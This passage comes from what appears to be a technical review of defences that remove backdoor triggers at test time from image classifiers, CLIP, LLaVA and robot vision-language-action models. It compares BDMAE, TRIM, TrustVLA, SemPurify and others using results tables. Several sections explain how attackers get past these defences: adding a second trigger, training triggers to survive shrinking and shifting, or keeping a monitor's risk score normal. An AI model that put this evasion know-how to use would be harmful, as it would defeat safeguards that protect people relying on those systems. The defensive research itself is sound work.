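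BDMAE again had trouble with large pictures. On 50 ImageNet classes, Chen and colleagues found that it lowered clean accuracy by 9 to 15 points, in line with the 11 points originally reported. ASR was 3.51% for an ordinary patch, but BDMAE often failed against another patch attack, Adaptive-Patch, which had an ASR of 69.40%. Adaptive-Patch is designed to stop the network from representing poisoned and clean pictures in clearly different ways. On CIFAR-10, BDMAE had kept its ASR to 10.30%.

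Researchers have also tried BDMAE on newer kinds of model. Yu and colleagues used an invisible trigger to attack CLIP, which matches pictures with text. BDMAE left an ASR of 35.59% on a set of everyday objects and 49.33% on cats and dogs. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used BDMAE as a baseline defence for LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures in words. They report that their own defence, which suppresses parts of the picture that draw abnormal attention inside the model, did much better than defences that alter pixels. BDMAE is not well suited to such a model because its label score assumes a fixed list of labels, and a written answer can be reworded without changing its meaning.

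### When a nearly unchanged picture is a bad sign

Yu and colleagues also measured how closely each defence's output resembled the original picture, and BDMAE came first in most settings. A defence should preserve the picture's content, but a close resemblance doesn't show that BDMAE removed the trigger, because it repaints only the patches it has flagged. If it flags the wrong ones, it changes a few harmless patches and leaves the trigger in, and the output still looks very much like the input.

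The average SSIM was almost the same for pictures with a patch trigger (0.93) and those with a blended cartoon (0.92), although on CIFAR-10 BDMAE removed the patch almost every time and almost never removed the cartoon. Similarity is therefore a poor indicator of whether the defence worked.

Warped pictures had the highest similarity of all, with an SSIM of 0.99 and a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 40.41 decibels, compared with 30.41 decibels for clean pictures. PSNR is logarithmic, so this ten-decibel difference means that BDMAE altered warped pictures only about a tenth as much as clean ones, measured by mean squared error.

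The scoring formulas may explain this. When BDMAE hides part of a warped picture, the autoencoder fills the hole using the warped surroundings. Because the warp shifts the picture's own content only slightly, the restoration can match the warped original well, which keeps the image score low. A sticker would disappear from the restoration and raise the score.

The label score doesn't help either, because it doesn't single out a region. Every random mask leaves 49 warped patches scattered over the picture. If these are enough to activate the backdoor, the label never changes and every patch scores 0. If they are not, the label changes every time and every patch scores about 0.75.

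If the label never changes, the average of the two scores before refinement can reach the lowest threshold of 0.4 only when the image score is at least 0.8, meaning an SSIM of 0.2 or less. Few patches of a warped picture are likely to differ that much from their restorations, so BDMAE would probably repaint almost nothing and the classifier would receive the warp nearly intact. Even if BDMAE flagged a large area, its limit would leave at least three quarters of the warp in place.

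The fidelity figures are not split by dataset, so they can't be matched exactly to an attack success rate. This account fits Imagenette well, where the reported average implies that about 98.4% of warped pictures were still assigned to the attacker's class, but it fits traffic signs badly, where the attack success rate was only 14.64%.

### Two different results for the same warp attack

The retests disagree about warps on CIFAR-10. After the defence, the ASR was 99.92% in the 2025 retest and 57.27% in the 2026 one. Both backdoors worked on more than 99.8% of pictures before the defence, so their original strength does not explain the gap. Chen and colleagues used ResNet-18 and poisoned 10% of the training data, while Yu and colleagues used ResNet-34 and poisoned 5%.

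The warps were probably different too. Chen and colleagues kept the default 4 by 4 grid of Nguyen and Tran, who found the warp almost invisible with grids smaller than 6 by 6. Yu and colleagues matched the grid to the size of the picture. On CIFAR-10 that gives 32 by 32 points, or one random displacement per pixel, so neighbouring pixels can move in unrelated directions and the result is closer to a fine scramble than a gentle bend. The autoencoder can't predict a scramble from the surrounding pixels and will repaint any patch smoothly, which should raise the image score.

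This would explain why BDMAE did better in 2026, but it is a guess, because neither team varied only the grid. The SSIM of 0.99 also counts against this explanation, because it suggests that BDMAE repainted very little on at least some of the scrambled pictures. The choice of network also matters, since Chen and colleagues found an ASR of about 97% for warps on two other convolutional networks but 43.71% on a vision transformer. The disagreement makes little practical difference to a defender, because even in the better result the model classified only a third of warped pictures correctly.

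When Chen and colleagues raised BDMAE's masking ratio against a patch trigger, so that it hid more of each picture, ASR fell, but so did clean accuracy. If the trigger might cover the whole picture, Sun and colleagues suggest transforming the whole picture before running BDMAE, and leave this to future work.

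## TRIM and TrustVLA: painting out one region at a time and watching the output

BDMAE hides three quarters of a picture at a time and compares many random masks to work out which patches matter. A more direct test is to remove only one region and see whether the answer changes. TRIM (Trigger Removal by Identifying Manipulated Regions), a defence from September 2026, does this for image classifiers and needs only the labels they output. TrustVLA, from July 2026, does it for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. It reads the model's internal states and measures how far a risk score falls when a region is removed.

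### How TRIM tests a region

TRIM first divides the picture with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines objects and their parts. A segment can follow the edge of a sticker, which BDMAE's square patches can't do. TRIM then drops every segment that covers more than a quarter of the picture, since a segment that large is probably the object itself. It inpaints each remaining segment s on its own, gives the resulting picture xₛ to the classifier f, and computes

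d(s) = 1 if f(xₛ) ≠ f(x), and 0 otherwise

Here x is the original picture. TRIM flags the segments with d = 1, inpaints all of them together, and returns the classifier's label for the result.

In one TRIM example, a photograph shows a desk with a cassette player, and a yellow square in the bottom right corner makes the classifier output "tench", a kind of fish. TRIM removes the player's door, a red object, a black box, a computer mouse, a sheet of paper and the base of a monitor, one at a time, and the output remains "tench" each time. When TRIM removes the yellow square, the output changes to "cassette player".

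Testing every segment of every picture is slow, so TRIM keeps a cache. A small separate network turns each segment into a list of numbers, and TRIM compares the list with those of segments it has already tested. If the similarity is at least 0.9, where 1 means identical, TRIM reuses the earlier result. After 1,000 pictures, 10.23% of candidate segments on CIFAR-10 still needed inpainting. On ImageNet-10, the ten-class subset also known as Imagenette, the figure was 27.66%, because segments of larger photographs are less often alike.

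### The area limit and other settings

The quarter-of-the-picture limit matters a good deal. TRIM's developers varied it and measured the attack success rate after the defence:

| Largest segment allowed | CIFAR-10: segments tested, ASR | ImageNet-10: segments tested, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the picture | 2.81; 7.5% | 47.82; 10.5% |
| 20% | 3.71; 2.1% | 51.01; 3.2% |
| 30% | 4.24; 2.0% | 52.70; 3.0% |
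| 50% | 4.83; 4.8% | 54.74; 6.2% |
| No limit | 6.39; 8.5% | 57.25; 10.6% |

A tight limit presumably fails when SAM merges the trigger with its surroundings into a segment too big to test. A loose limit probably fails because of the final inpainting, since testing more segments can't hide a trigger that TRIM would otherwise have found. A big segment that contains the trigger also passes the test, and once TRIM has repainted half the picture, the classifier is close to guessing. With only ten classes, it will sometimes guess the attacker's target class.

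The developers chose 25% because ASR was lowest around there. To their credit, they then kept it fixed for all attacks, but a defender with no triggered pictures couldn't have chosen it that way.

TRIM is more sensitive to other settings. On a subset of ImageNet-10 with a 24-by-24-pixel patch, the undefended classifier classified 79.11% of clean pictures correctly. Raising the ratio of candidate regions that TRIM could repaint from 0.15 to 0.50 cut clean accuracy from 78.5% to 38.2% and increased ASR from 3.6% to 12.1%. Loosening the cache's similarity threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 cut clean accuracy from 73.1% to 24.9%, probably because harmless regions began to match stored triggers. These figures are hard to reconcile with the developers' description of TRIM as robust across a wide range of settings.

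### TRIM's results, and what "Blended" means

The main tests used a ResNet-50 classifier with 10% of its training pictures poisoned. "Physical" triggers imitate printed objects, "label-consistent" attacks keep the correct labels on the poisoned pictures, and "dynamic" triggers vary from picture to picture.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy; ASR | ImageNet-10: clean accuracy; ASR |
|---|---|---|
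| Patch | 91.29% → 87.22%; 97.17% → 3.30% | 85.12% → 78.68%; 96.03% → 5.98% |
| "Blended" | 90.98% → 87.87%; 100% → 6.13% | 83.26% → 77.12%; 99.97% → 6.12% |
| Physical | 93.72% → 84.50%; 99.99% → 4.70% | 79.75% → 78.37%; 88.64% → 5.18% |
| Label-consistent | 92.03% → 82.53%; 99.01% → 1.16% | 75.16% → 71.50%; 97.16% → 2.10% |
| Dynamic | 91.41% → 87.01%; 93.53% → 3.56% | 84.63% → 78.37%; 10.46% → 5.90% |
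| Average | 91.89% → 85.83%; 97.94% → 3.77% | 81.58% → 76.81%; 78.45% → 5.06% |

With the defence, ASR is low everywhere, but clean accuracy falls by about six points on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet-10. The ImageNet-10 average should exclude the dynamic backdoor, whose ASR was 10.46% with no defence. That is about what chance would give with ten classes, so there was hardly an attack to stop. Excluding that row, the defence lowers the average ASR from 95.5% to 4.8%. The main results omit recovered accuracy.

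The "Blended" row probably doesn't show that TRIM can handle whole-image triggers, which defeated BDMAE. The developers label the whole comparison as using triggers of 3 by 3 pixels, and a blend confined to nine pixels is a faint patch. Sun and colleagues had also used "blended" for a faint square in one corner. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), which covers a closely related defence called CLIPGuard, describes its blended triggers as semi-transparent overlays but doesn't give their size.

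The 3 by 3 label is also questionable for ImageNet-10. A trigger that size covers only nine pixels of a picture 256 pixels wide, and TRIM's sensitivity tests never kept segments of fewer than 32 pixels. Either the triggers were larger than the label suggests, or TRIM removed them as part of a larger region. In any case, the row can't support a claim about a cartoon blended across the full picture. TRIM's tests included no warps either.

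TRIM performed worst against input-specific triggers. On CIFAR-10, it cut ASR from 98.12% to 16.34%, slightly worse than the 13.0% that Sun and colleagues reported for BDMAE in their own tests. TRIM's developers suggest that a pattern that changes with each picture rarely matches anything in the cache and is harder to isolate as a region.

The running time depends almost entirely on the inpainting. For large pictures, TRIM uses the image generator Stable Diffusion, which takes 5.87 seconds per inpainting. The classical alternative fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and takes 0.02 seconds. For an ImageNet-10 picture with 51 segments to test and an empty cache, inpainting takes about five minutes with Stable Diffusion and about one second with the classical method.

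TRIM's own reported totals are much lower, at about 7.2 seconds of inpainting for 51 segments. That is 0.14 seconds per segment, about a fortieth of the diffusion time it reports elsewhere, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. The paper calls the method "deployment-tunable", but for anything like a car, the classical method is the only realistic option.

### Why removing something harmless can change the answer

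Removing harmless objects from the cassette-player photograph changed nothing, as expected when a trigger is present, because the trigger determines the output and the rest of the picture hardly matters. Clean pictures are a harder test because TRIM, like Februus, can remove something needed for correct classification.

A false alarm is also more harmful with TRIM than with BDMAE. BDMAE can repaint a harmless patch without changing the label, but TRIM flags a region only if repainting it changes the label. If TRIM flags a single region of a clean picture and fills it the same way in the final version, the classifier's correct label is replaced by a wrong one. In TRIM's tests with less common triggers, the false positive rate was between 2.92% and 6.19%.

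Blacking out a region can change the prediction even when the region isn't part of the object. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded how the predictions changed. A ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. With a quarter of the picture gone, its predictions had little to do with the content and drifted towards classes such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle". The classifier was treating the black squares as part of the scene. A vision transformer that skipped the missing patches mostly kept its original predictions.

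TRIM's inpainting should do less damage than black squares, but it doesn't remove the problem. According to *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), filling a gap with generated content can introduce artefacts. If a classifier gives "cat" and "dog" similar scores, a slightly odd patch of generated carpet may be enough to change its prediction.

Each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. If inpainting a harmless segment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping the label, the chance of at least one flip over 51 independent tests is 1 − 0.999⁵¹, or about 5%. The risk is higher for larger, busier photographs because they have more segments.

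### Two triggers, each of them sufficient

Testing regions one at a time can also miss triggers when an image contains more than one. Suppose a stop sign carries two stickers, and the attacker has trained the network to answer "speed limit" if it finds either one. Painting out one sticker leaves the other in place, so the network still answers "speed limit".

| Picture given to the classifier | Label | d |
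|---|---|---|
| Both stickers present | Speed limit | – |
| A removed | Speed limit, because of B | 0 |
| B removed | Speed limit, because of A | 0 |
| Both removed | Stop | never tested |

TRIM flags neither sticker and returns the picture unchanged. The attacker can exploit this just by adding a second sticker, without knowing TRIM's settings.

The difficulty is older than backdoor defences and applies to any method that explains a prediction by removing one thing at a time. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) illustrates it with a small network that has two inputs, both set to 1. Changing either input to 0 leaves the output the same, so neither appears to matter. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) repeats the experiment with two patches in a picture, either of which is enough for the prediction. A method that searched for the smallest sufficient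 region usually found only one of them. A defender who found only one of two stickers in this way would leave the other able to trigger the backdoor.

The TRIM paper acknowledges that the method can miss triggers if removing them one at a time leaves the output unchanged. It still reports that TRIM cut the attack success rate from 91.56% to 3.45% on CIFAR-10 pictures with two triggers. The paper's illustrated examples suggest why the final rate is so low. In one, a yellow square makes the classifier read a 30 speed limit as 50, while a patch of noise makes it read 80. If the yellow square dominates, removing it changes the label from 50 to 80, so TRIM flags the square. The noise stays in the picture, and the classifier may well label it 80. That label is also the attacker's doing, but a count of pictures labelled 50 would record a success for the defence. If the CIFAR-10 test followed the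 same design, it did not include the harder case, in which removing either trigger alone leaves the label unchanged.

TRIM easily handles the opposite case, where the backdoor needs most of a trigger's pieces. Against such a distributed trigger, it cut the attack success rate from 88.21% to 2.03%.

Once TRIM has caught sticker A in a picture where it appeared alone, it can use its cache to recognise and remove A later, even when B is also there. But the cache also records regions that TRIM judged harmless. If the first picture with either sticker contains both, TRIM could record both as harmless and skip them from then on.

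Testing pairs of segments would solve the problem for two stickers. A CIFAR-10 picture with about four segments has only six pairs, but a picture with 51 segments has 1,275, and the attacker can always add a third sticker. BDMAE's random masks work better against two stickers because a single mask often hides both.

### TrustVLA: looking for a fall in the risk score

TRIM tests only whether the label changes, so it misses any effect too small to change it. CLIPGuard uses a graded test for CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text. It removes a region and measures how far CLIP's numerical representation of the picture moves and how much the match with the most likely captions weakens. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that CLIPGuard reduced the average ASR of four standard attacks on ImageNet pictures from 98.07% to 4.18%.

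*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a graded test to vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove" and produce a robot's next movement. These models have no class label to monitor, and an attack may make the task fail in many ways, such as by making the arm wander. TrustVLA therefore monitors the model's internal states, which requires white-box access. It also needs a few clean runs of the robot for calibration.

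OpenVLA, the main model in the tests, represents the camera image as a 16 by 16 grid of tokens, each a vector that the model's layers update in turn. At each layer, TrustVLA passes a token's vector through the model's output stage to get one score for each of the V entries in its vocabulary. Adding up the exponentials of these scores gives the token's total evidence E, and from this TrustVLA computes an uncertainty:

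u = V / (E + 2V)

More evidence means lower uncertainty u. In a clean image, u varies from place to place. A trigger makes u lower and more uniform across the image in the late layers, and unusually uneven in the first layer. TrustVLA standardises five such statistics against the clean runs and adds them up into a risk score R. If R stays below a threshold τ, also taken from the clean runs, the robot carries on as usual.

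If R exceeds τ, TrustVLA looks for the region responsible. It shortlists tokens that receive much more attention in the late layers than on average over all layers, and forms compact regions of up to 16 tokens, or about 6% of the image, around them. It then masks each region S in turn and computes the drop in the score:

Δ(S) = R(x) − R(x with S masked)

TrustVLA considers only regions whose masking lowers the score R to τ or below, and among those it prefers a large drop and a small area. Suppose R is 10 and τ is 4. Masking a four-token region lowers R to 5, which is not enough. Masking a six-token region lowers it to 3, and masking a 14-token region lowers it to 2.5. With a penalty of 0.2 per token, the six-token region gets 7 − 1.2 = 5.8 and the 14-token region gets 7.5 − 2.8 = 4.7, so TrustVLA picks the six-token region. It may then add neighbouring tokens whose masking produces similar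 drops, before it inpaints the region and runs the model to get the next movement. If no region lowers the score enough, TrustVLA reports a failure, and the robot should stop.

This last rule helps TrustVLA handle the two-sticker problem better than TRIM does. If masking either sticker alone leaves the score high, TrustVLA won't restore the right behaviour, but it should at least stop.

Bera, an earlier robot defence described in *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), compares each token with a reference set from successful clean runs. It picks out tokens that are both statistically unusual and the focus of attention in the deeper layers, then masks and reconstructs them without first testing whether removing them changes the output. A harmless but unfamiliar mug could in principle meet both conditions and be masked.

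### How often the robots finished their tasks

Fu and colleagues tested TrustVLA against two attacks on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks in four suites, with 500 runs for each condition. BadVLA plants the backdoor during fine-tuning, and INFUSE places it in parts of the model that later fine-tuning barely alters, so it survives retraining on clean data. Without a defence, the robot completed between 92.6% and 98.6% of tasks when no trigger was visible and none when a trigger was visible.

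Since there is no single target class, Fu and colleagues define attack success as the share of normal performance that the trigger takes away. If the defended robot succeeds in 99.0% of runs without a trigger and 90.6% with one, attack success is (99.0 − 90.6) / 99.0, or 8.5%.

| Suite, with a typical task | BadVLA: success without and with trigger; share lost | INFUSE: success without and with trigger; share lost |
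|---|---|---|
| Spatial (pick up the bowl next to the ramekin) | 98.2%, 97.6%; 0.6% | 97.4%, 97.4%; 0.0% |
| Object (put the ketchup in the basket) | 99.0%, 90.6%; 8.5% | 98.0%, 97.4%; 0.6% |
| Goal (put the bowl on the stove) | 97.8%, 88.6%; 9.4% | 95.0%, 93.4%; 1.7% |
| LIBERO-10 (put both the soup and the tomato sauce in the basket) | 92.8%, 84.0%; 9.5% | 92.4%, 86.6%; 6.3% |

These are success rates on the original task, so they are comparable to recovered accuracy. There were no false alarms in 4,000 clean runs. Compressing the camera image or adding noise to it had no effect on either attack. A simple form of model repair, resetting the 20% of model components that had changed most since the clean original, still left an average attack success of 99.9% for BadVLA and 60.1% for INFUSE.

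TrustVLA is also much faster than TRIM with diffusion. It added between 6 and 21 milliseconds per movement on clean runs and up to 50 on triggered ones, while the model itself takes a little over 100. TrustVLA is faster because it searches only after the risk score raises an alarm, whereas TRIM has no alarm and has to search every picture.

### Giving the defence the right answer

When a triggered run fails despite the defence, TrustVLA may have painted over the wrong region, or it may have painted over the right one but spoiled the scene with the inpainting. To separate these causes, Fu and colleagues used ordinary inpainting with an oracle mask, which they placed on the true trigger themselves. Lin and colleagues had run the reverse experiment on heatmaps, with a fallible region and perfect restoration.

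| Suite (BadVLA) | No trigger, TrustVLA running | Trigger, oracle mask | Trigger, TrustVLA's own mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.2% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| Object | 99.0% | 97.6% | 90.6% |
| Goal | 97.8% | 97.0% | 88.6% |
| LIBERO-10 | 92.8% | 91.6% | 84.0% |
| Average | 97.0% | 96.1% | 90.2% |

With the oracle mask, the robot performed within 1.4 points of its level without a trigger, a difference no larger than the sampling error for 500 runs. Using TrustVLA's own mask lowered performance by another 5.9 points on average. Nearly nine tenths of the remaining loss therefore came from errors in the mask rather than from inpainting.

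Not all of that is due to bad localisation. On the Goal suite, the risk score failed to raise an alarm in 11 of the 500 triggered runs, so missed detections may account for up to 2.2 of the 8.4 points there. The oracle also shows only that inpainting is harmless when the mask fits. If TrustVLA's mask covers the trigger and half a bowl, the loss of the bowl counts as a localisation error, even though inpainting erased it. In a smaller test on LIBERO-10, all five failures in 50 triggered runs came from two tasks that leave little room for a mask that is slightly too big. One involved a mug, a pudding and a plate, and the other required putting a book into a narrow compartment.

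Fu and colleagues also tested the search with parts swapped out, using 200 triggered runs per suite. Choosing regions by attention alone gave an average success rate of 74.0%. Choosing the largest drop in the risk score raised it to 81.0%, which supports testing regions rather than relying on attention. The preference for small areas added nothing by itself (79.8%). Most of the remaining gain, to 88.4%, came from the step that adds similar neighbours, though its effect varied by suite. It raised the success rate on LIBERO-10 from 57.0% to 83.5% but coincided with a fall from 86.5% to 74.0% on Goal, where the mask sometimes spread too far.

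TrustVLA was less effective on long tasks with a second model, π0.5. Attack success was 0.44% on Spatial but 24.06% on LIBERO-10. On a real robot arm, with a purple wooden block as the trigger, the backdoored model stacked blocks correctly in 28 of 30 attempts without the trigger and one of 30 with it. TrustVLA raised the number of successes with the trigger to 24. In a task with toy strawberries, the model succeeded 17 times without the trigger, once with it, and 15 times with the trigger and TrustVLA.

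An attacker who knows about TrustVLA could train the backdoor to keep the risk score normal. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of this attack on the Spatial suite, and TrustVLA raised the alarm in all 50 triggered runs of each. The test was small and run by the defence's own developers, who do not claim that TrustVLA is robust to such attackers. They also exclude triggers that fill the whole image, such as a colour filter over the camera, and triggers that are part of an object the robot needs. TrustVLA may detect these, but it has no small region to paint out, and the intended response is to stop the robot.

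## SemPurify and other defences that rewrite the whole image

Other defences disturb every pixel of every image, without first looking for a trigger, to try to break any that is there. They then restore enough of the content for the classifier to recognise it. In principle, this works on a faint cartoon laid over the image or a warp as well as on a sticker.

### Shrinking and padding

ShrinkPad, the simplest version, alters the picture without trying to restore it. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, found that an ordinary patch works only close to its training position. Moving a 3 by 3 square by two or three pixels on a CIFAR-10 picture cut ASR from 100% to below 50%. ShrinkPad shrinks a 32 by 32 picture to, say, 28 by 28, and places it at a random position on a black 32 by 32 background. This makes the trigger smaller and slightly smoother, and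 moves it away from its training position.

This four-pixel shrink cut ASR from 100% to 1.6% on one network and 1.5% on another, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 and 2.7 points. Flipping the picture left to right also worked and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point, but it did nothing against a symmetrical trigger.

The same paper describes how an attacker can get around ShrinkPad by randomly flipping, shrinking and shifting the triggered pictures during training. The network then learns the trigger in many positions, and ASR for the patch stays at 100% under ShrinkPad. This training also makes physical attacks work, because a sticker photographed from different distances changes in size and position. Yu and colleagues tested ShrinkPad against PhysicalBA, a version of this attack from *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), and found that it left PhysicalBA's ASR at 91.14%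 on CIFAR-10.

Another result from that retest shows that a low ASR can be misleading. When the trigger was noise blended into CIFAR-10 pictures, ShrinkPad cut ASR to 0.56%, the lowest of the six defences compared, but recovered accuracy was only 36.85%. At least 62% of the triggered pictures received a label that was neither the attacker's nor the correct one. Clean accuracy also fell, from 87.96% to 59.14%, so much of the damage was unrelated to the trigger. Chen and colleagues found a fall of only about seven points on CIFAR-10, so Yu and colleagues may have used a stronger setting.

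### Blurring a picture and restoring it by diffusion

Later defences repair the damage with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise. To train one, its developers take a picture x₀ and mix in random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The value ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises. At ᾱₜ = 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the picture plus 0.6 times the noise, and at the last step hardly any of the picture remains. The network learns to predict the noise in xₜ. To generate a picture, it starts from noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. A model trained on ordinary photographs has learned to draw churches and road signs, but its training data probably didn't include the attacker's trigger. The defender hopes it will redraw the church and leave out the trigger.

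Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, built ZIP on this bet. ZIP blurs the picture by averaging small blocks of pixels, then uses the blurred copy to keep the diffusion model close to the original. If A stands for the averaging and A⁺ for enlarging the result back to full size, any picture x splits into two parts:

x = A⁺Ax + (x − A⁺Ax)

The term A⁺Ax is the coarse content that remains after averaging, and the term with the bracket is the fine detail that averaging removes. If two neighbouring pixels have values of 90 and 110 and ZIP averages them, the coarse part is 100 and 100, and the detail is −10 and +10. At every step, ZIP takes the coarse part from the blurred picture, and the diffusion model generates the detail.

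The blurred picture also contains a blurred trigger. The exact formula would subtract it, but the defender doesn't know the trigger, so ZIP omits that term. Shi and colleagues argue that triggers are usually slight, that blurring weakens them further, and that the term matters little in the early steps. For the later steps, they use a better approximation.

This is reasonable for random noise, which mostly averages out, but less so for a solid patch. Suppose ZIP averages a 4-by-4 block of pixels that all had the value 90 until a white trigger changed four of them to 255. The average is (12 · 90 + 4 · 255) / 16, or about 131, so a pale spot remains. If the trigger fills the block, the average is 255 and the blur doesn't weaken it at all.

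The retest in *Beyond Small Patches*, the paper that introduced TRIM, fits this account. ZIP left an ASR of 5.56% for 3×3-pixel patches and 39.12% for 7×7-pixel patches. *BadToken* (2025) also reports that trigger patterns, especially patches, remained recoverable after ZIP and could still activate a backdoor in LLaVA. According to *BDFirewall* (2025), ZIP fails because it treats every trigger the same way.

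*SampDetox* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) varies the amount of noise it adds across an image. It adds weak noise everywhere to break faint triggers, uses structural similarity to find regions that may hold a conspicuous one, and adds strong noise only there, because strong noise over the whole image would also destroy its content.

*DataElixir* (2023) introduced a diffusion defence for cleaning poisoned training sets, and Yu and colleagues apply it to incoming pictures. It purifies only the pictures that its detection step flags. This leaves most clean pictures unchanged, along with any triggered picture that the detection step misses.

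The DataElixir paper also tested diffusion models trained on poisoned pictures. A model trained on data containing a patch trigger failed to remove that patch, although it still removed other triggers. A defender who downloads a diffusion model therefore has to trust its source, which is the same problem they had with the classifier.

### How SemPurify guides the restoration

ZIP's diffusion model works only from the blurred image, so it must infer whatever the blur has hidden. SemPurify describes the image before blurring it and gives that description to its generator.

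SemPurify first runs the picture through the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), an image-tagging network. RAM's encoder turns the picture into embeddings, lists of numbers that record its visual features, and a second component turns these into word tags. In one example, a patch on a photograph of a church makes the backdoored classifier output "dog". RAM's tags for the clean photograph include "church", "clock", "tower" and "sky". When the patch is present, RAM adds the tags "daylight" and "lead to" but nothing about a dog, because the link between patch and dog exists only in the weights of the classifier, which is a separate network.

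SemPurify then blurs the picture. Finally, Stable Diffusion produces a new picture guided by three inputs. The blurred picture supplies the layout through an add-on network called ControlNet, the tags work like a written prompt, and the embeddings supply finer visual features through extra attention layers. Yu and colleagues used existing weights for the restoration network and did no further training on the test datasets.

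RAM processes the picture before the blur, so its embeddings may carry traces of the trigger past the blur. Yu and colleagues tested each kind of guidance separately on Imagenette, using a cartoon blended into the pictures as the trigger. Tags alone gave an ASR of 0.31% but recovered only 60.22% of triggered pictures. Embeddings alone recovered 72.58%, with an ASR of 6.96%. Using both recovered 77.65%, with an ASR of 6.11%. So the embeddings preserve detail that the classifier needs, but apparently also some of the trigger.

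Tags helped with the cartoon but made almost no difference for a patch, where recovered accuracy was 83.36% without them and 83.18% with them. Yu and colleagues didn't test a version with neither tags nor embeddings, so it is hard to know how much of SemPurify's advantage over ZIP comes from the guidance and how much from a more powerful image generator.

### SemPurify's results

The main comparison used a ResNet-34 classifier and five attacks: an ordinary patch, PhysicalBA, blended noise, a blended cartoon and a warp. Each cell gives average clean accuracy, ASR and recovered accuracy, in that order.

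| Defence | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.36%; 99.89%; 10.08% | 98.08%; 99.77%; 5.90% | 86.15%; 89.92%; 18.82% |
| ShrinkPad | 65.30%; 21.86%; 43.48% | 51.44%; 8.45%; 44.69% | 77.78%; 20.29%; 58.53% |
| ZIP | 75.66%; 2.73%; 71.71% | 81.30%; 6.77%; 75.29% | 81.25%; 6.61%; 78.79% |
| DataElixir | 88.57%; 1.32%; 68.94% | 94.83%; 13.62%; 34.34% | 86.25%; 34.37%; 55.73% |
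| SampDetox | 78.13%; 0.90%; 74.45% | 51.94%; 5.27%; 46.98% | 85.65%; 29.44%; 59.05% |
| SemPurify | 86.29%; 1.19%; 85.00% | 90.81%; 2.35%; 85.76% | 83.71%; 3.18%; 82.57% |

(Recovered accuracy isn't zero without a defence, probably because the count includes pictures that already belong to the target class.)

SemPurify recovered the most triggered pictures on all three datasets, while BDMAE recovered between 45% and 66% in the same tests. On CIFAR-10, SampDetox had the lowest ASR and DataElixir had the highest clean accuracy, but both did poorly in some tests on other datasets. SampDetox damaged traffic signs so badly that the classifier misread almost half of the clean ones. On Imagenette it did little harm to clean pictures, but it left an ASR of 97.71% for blended noise, and the noise was still visible in its output. DataElixir's ASR in the same test was 96.66%.

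DataElixir's traffic-sign results are another case where ASR is low but many answers are still wrong. Against the ordinary patch, ASR was 2.49%, but recovered accuracy was only 41.73%.

For warps on Imagenette, SemPurify reports a recovered accuracy of 82.34% in its main results but 76.91% in its test of tags and embeddings, for what should be the same system. Using the lower figure would reduce the Imagenette average from 82.57% to about 81.5%, which would still be the best in the table.

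Yu and colleagues also tested these defences against the invisible CLIP trigger from the BadCLIP attack, which they had used to test BDMAE. The cells again show clean accuracy, ASR and recovered accuracy.

| Defence | Everyday objects (Caltech101) | Cats and dogs (OxfordPets) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.00%; 98.30%; 2.60% | 96.00%; 99.30%; 5.50% |
| ShrinkPad | 91.70%; 0.90%; 91.00% | 93.40%; 47.90%; 51.30% |
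| ZIP | 90.70%; 1.10%; 90.70% | 90.20%; 5.70%; 90.40% |
| DataElixir | 90.39%; 0.33%; 91.27% | 95.02%; 6.26%; 91.44% |
| SampDetox | 90.61%; 0.33%; 91.16% | 89.26%; 4.08%; 92.11% |
| SemPurify | 91.30%; 0.20%; 91.30% | 93.40%; 3.20%; 93.30% |

SemPurify's lead is much smaller here. On everyday objects, even ShrinkPad came within 0.3 points of SemPurify's recovered accuracy. ShrinkPad takes less than 0.005 seconds per picture. On a data-centre graphics card, SemPurify took 0.51 seconds, ZIP 1.04, SampDetox 12.21 and DataElixir 15.29. SemPurify also used 5.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than three times as much as any of the others.

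A half-second delay is acceptable for sorting uploaded photographs, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about seven metres in that time, so a defence used in driving would need to be faster. *Lite-BD* (2026) returns to plain image transformations, applied in several stages, to keep the defence lightweight.

### Altered details, and triggers that look like content

On average, SemPurify lowered clean accuracy by about three points on CIFAR-10, seven on traffic signs and two on Imagenette. Some individual losses were larger. For the traffic-sign classifier with a warp backdoor, clean accuracy fell from 98.13% to 81.64%.

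How much accuracy ZIP cost also depended on the classifier. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, ZIP lowered accuracy from about 88% to 82.55% for the classifier with a patch backdoor and to 58.77% for the one with a warp backdoor. Perhaps a network that has learned to detect slight warps is also more sensitive to the slight changes that restoration makes.

These defences change the pictures more than you would expect from the accuracy figures. Yu and colleagues compared clean pictures before and after each defence. SemPurify's output had an SSIM of 0.86, compared with 0.76 for SampDetox, 0.70 for ZIP and 0.60 for DataElixir. Its PSNR of 28.09 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about ten brightness levels out of 255. In the examples with triggers, ZIP altered people, parachutes and statues, and DataElixir changed the details of a face.

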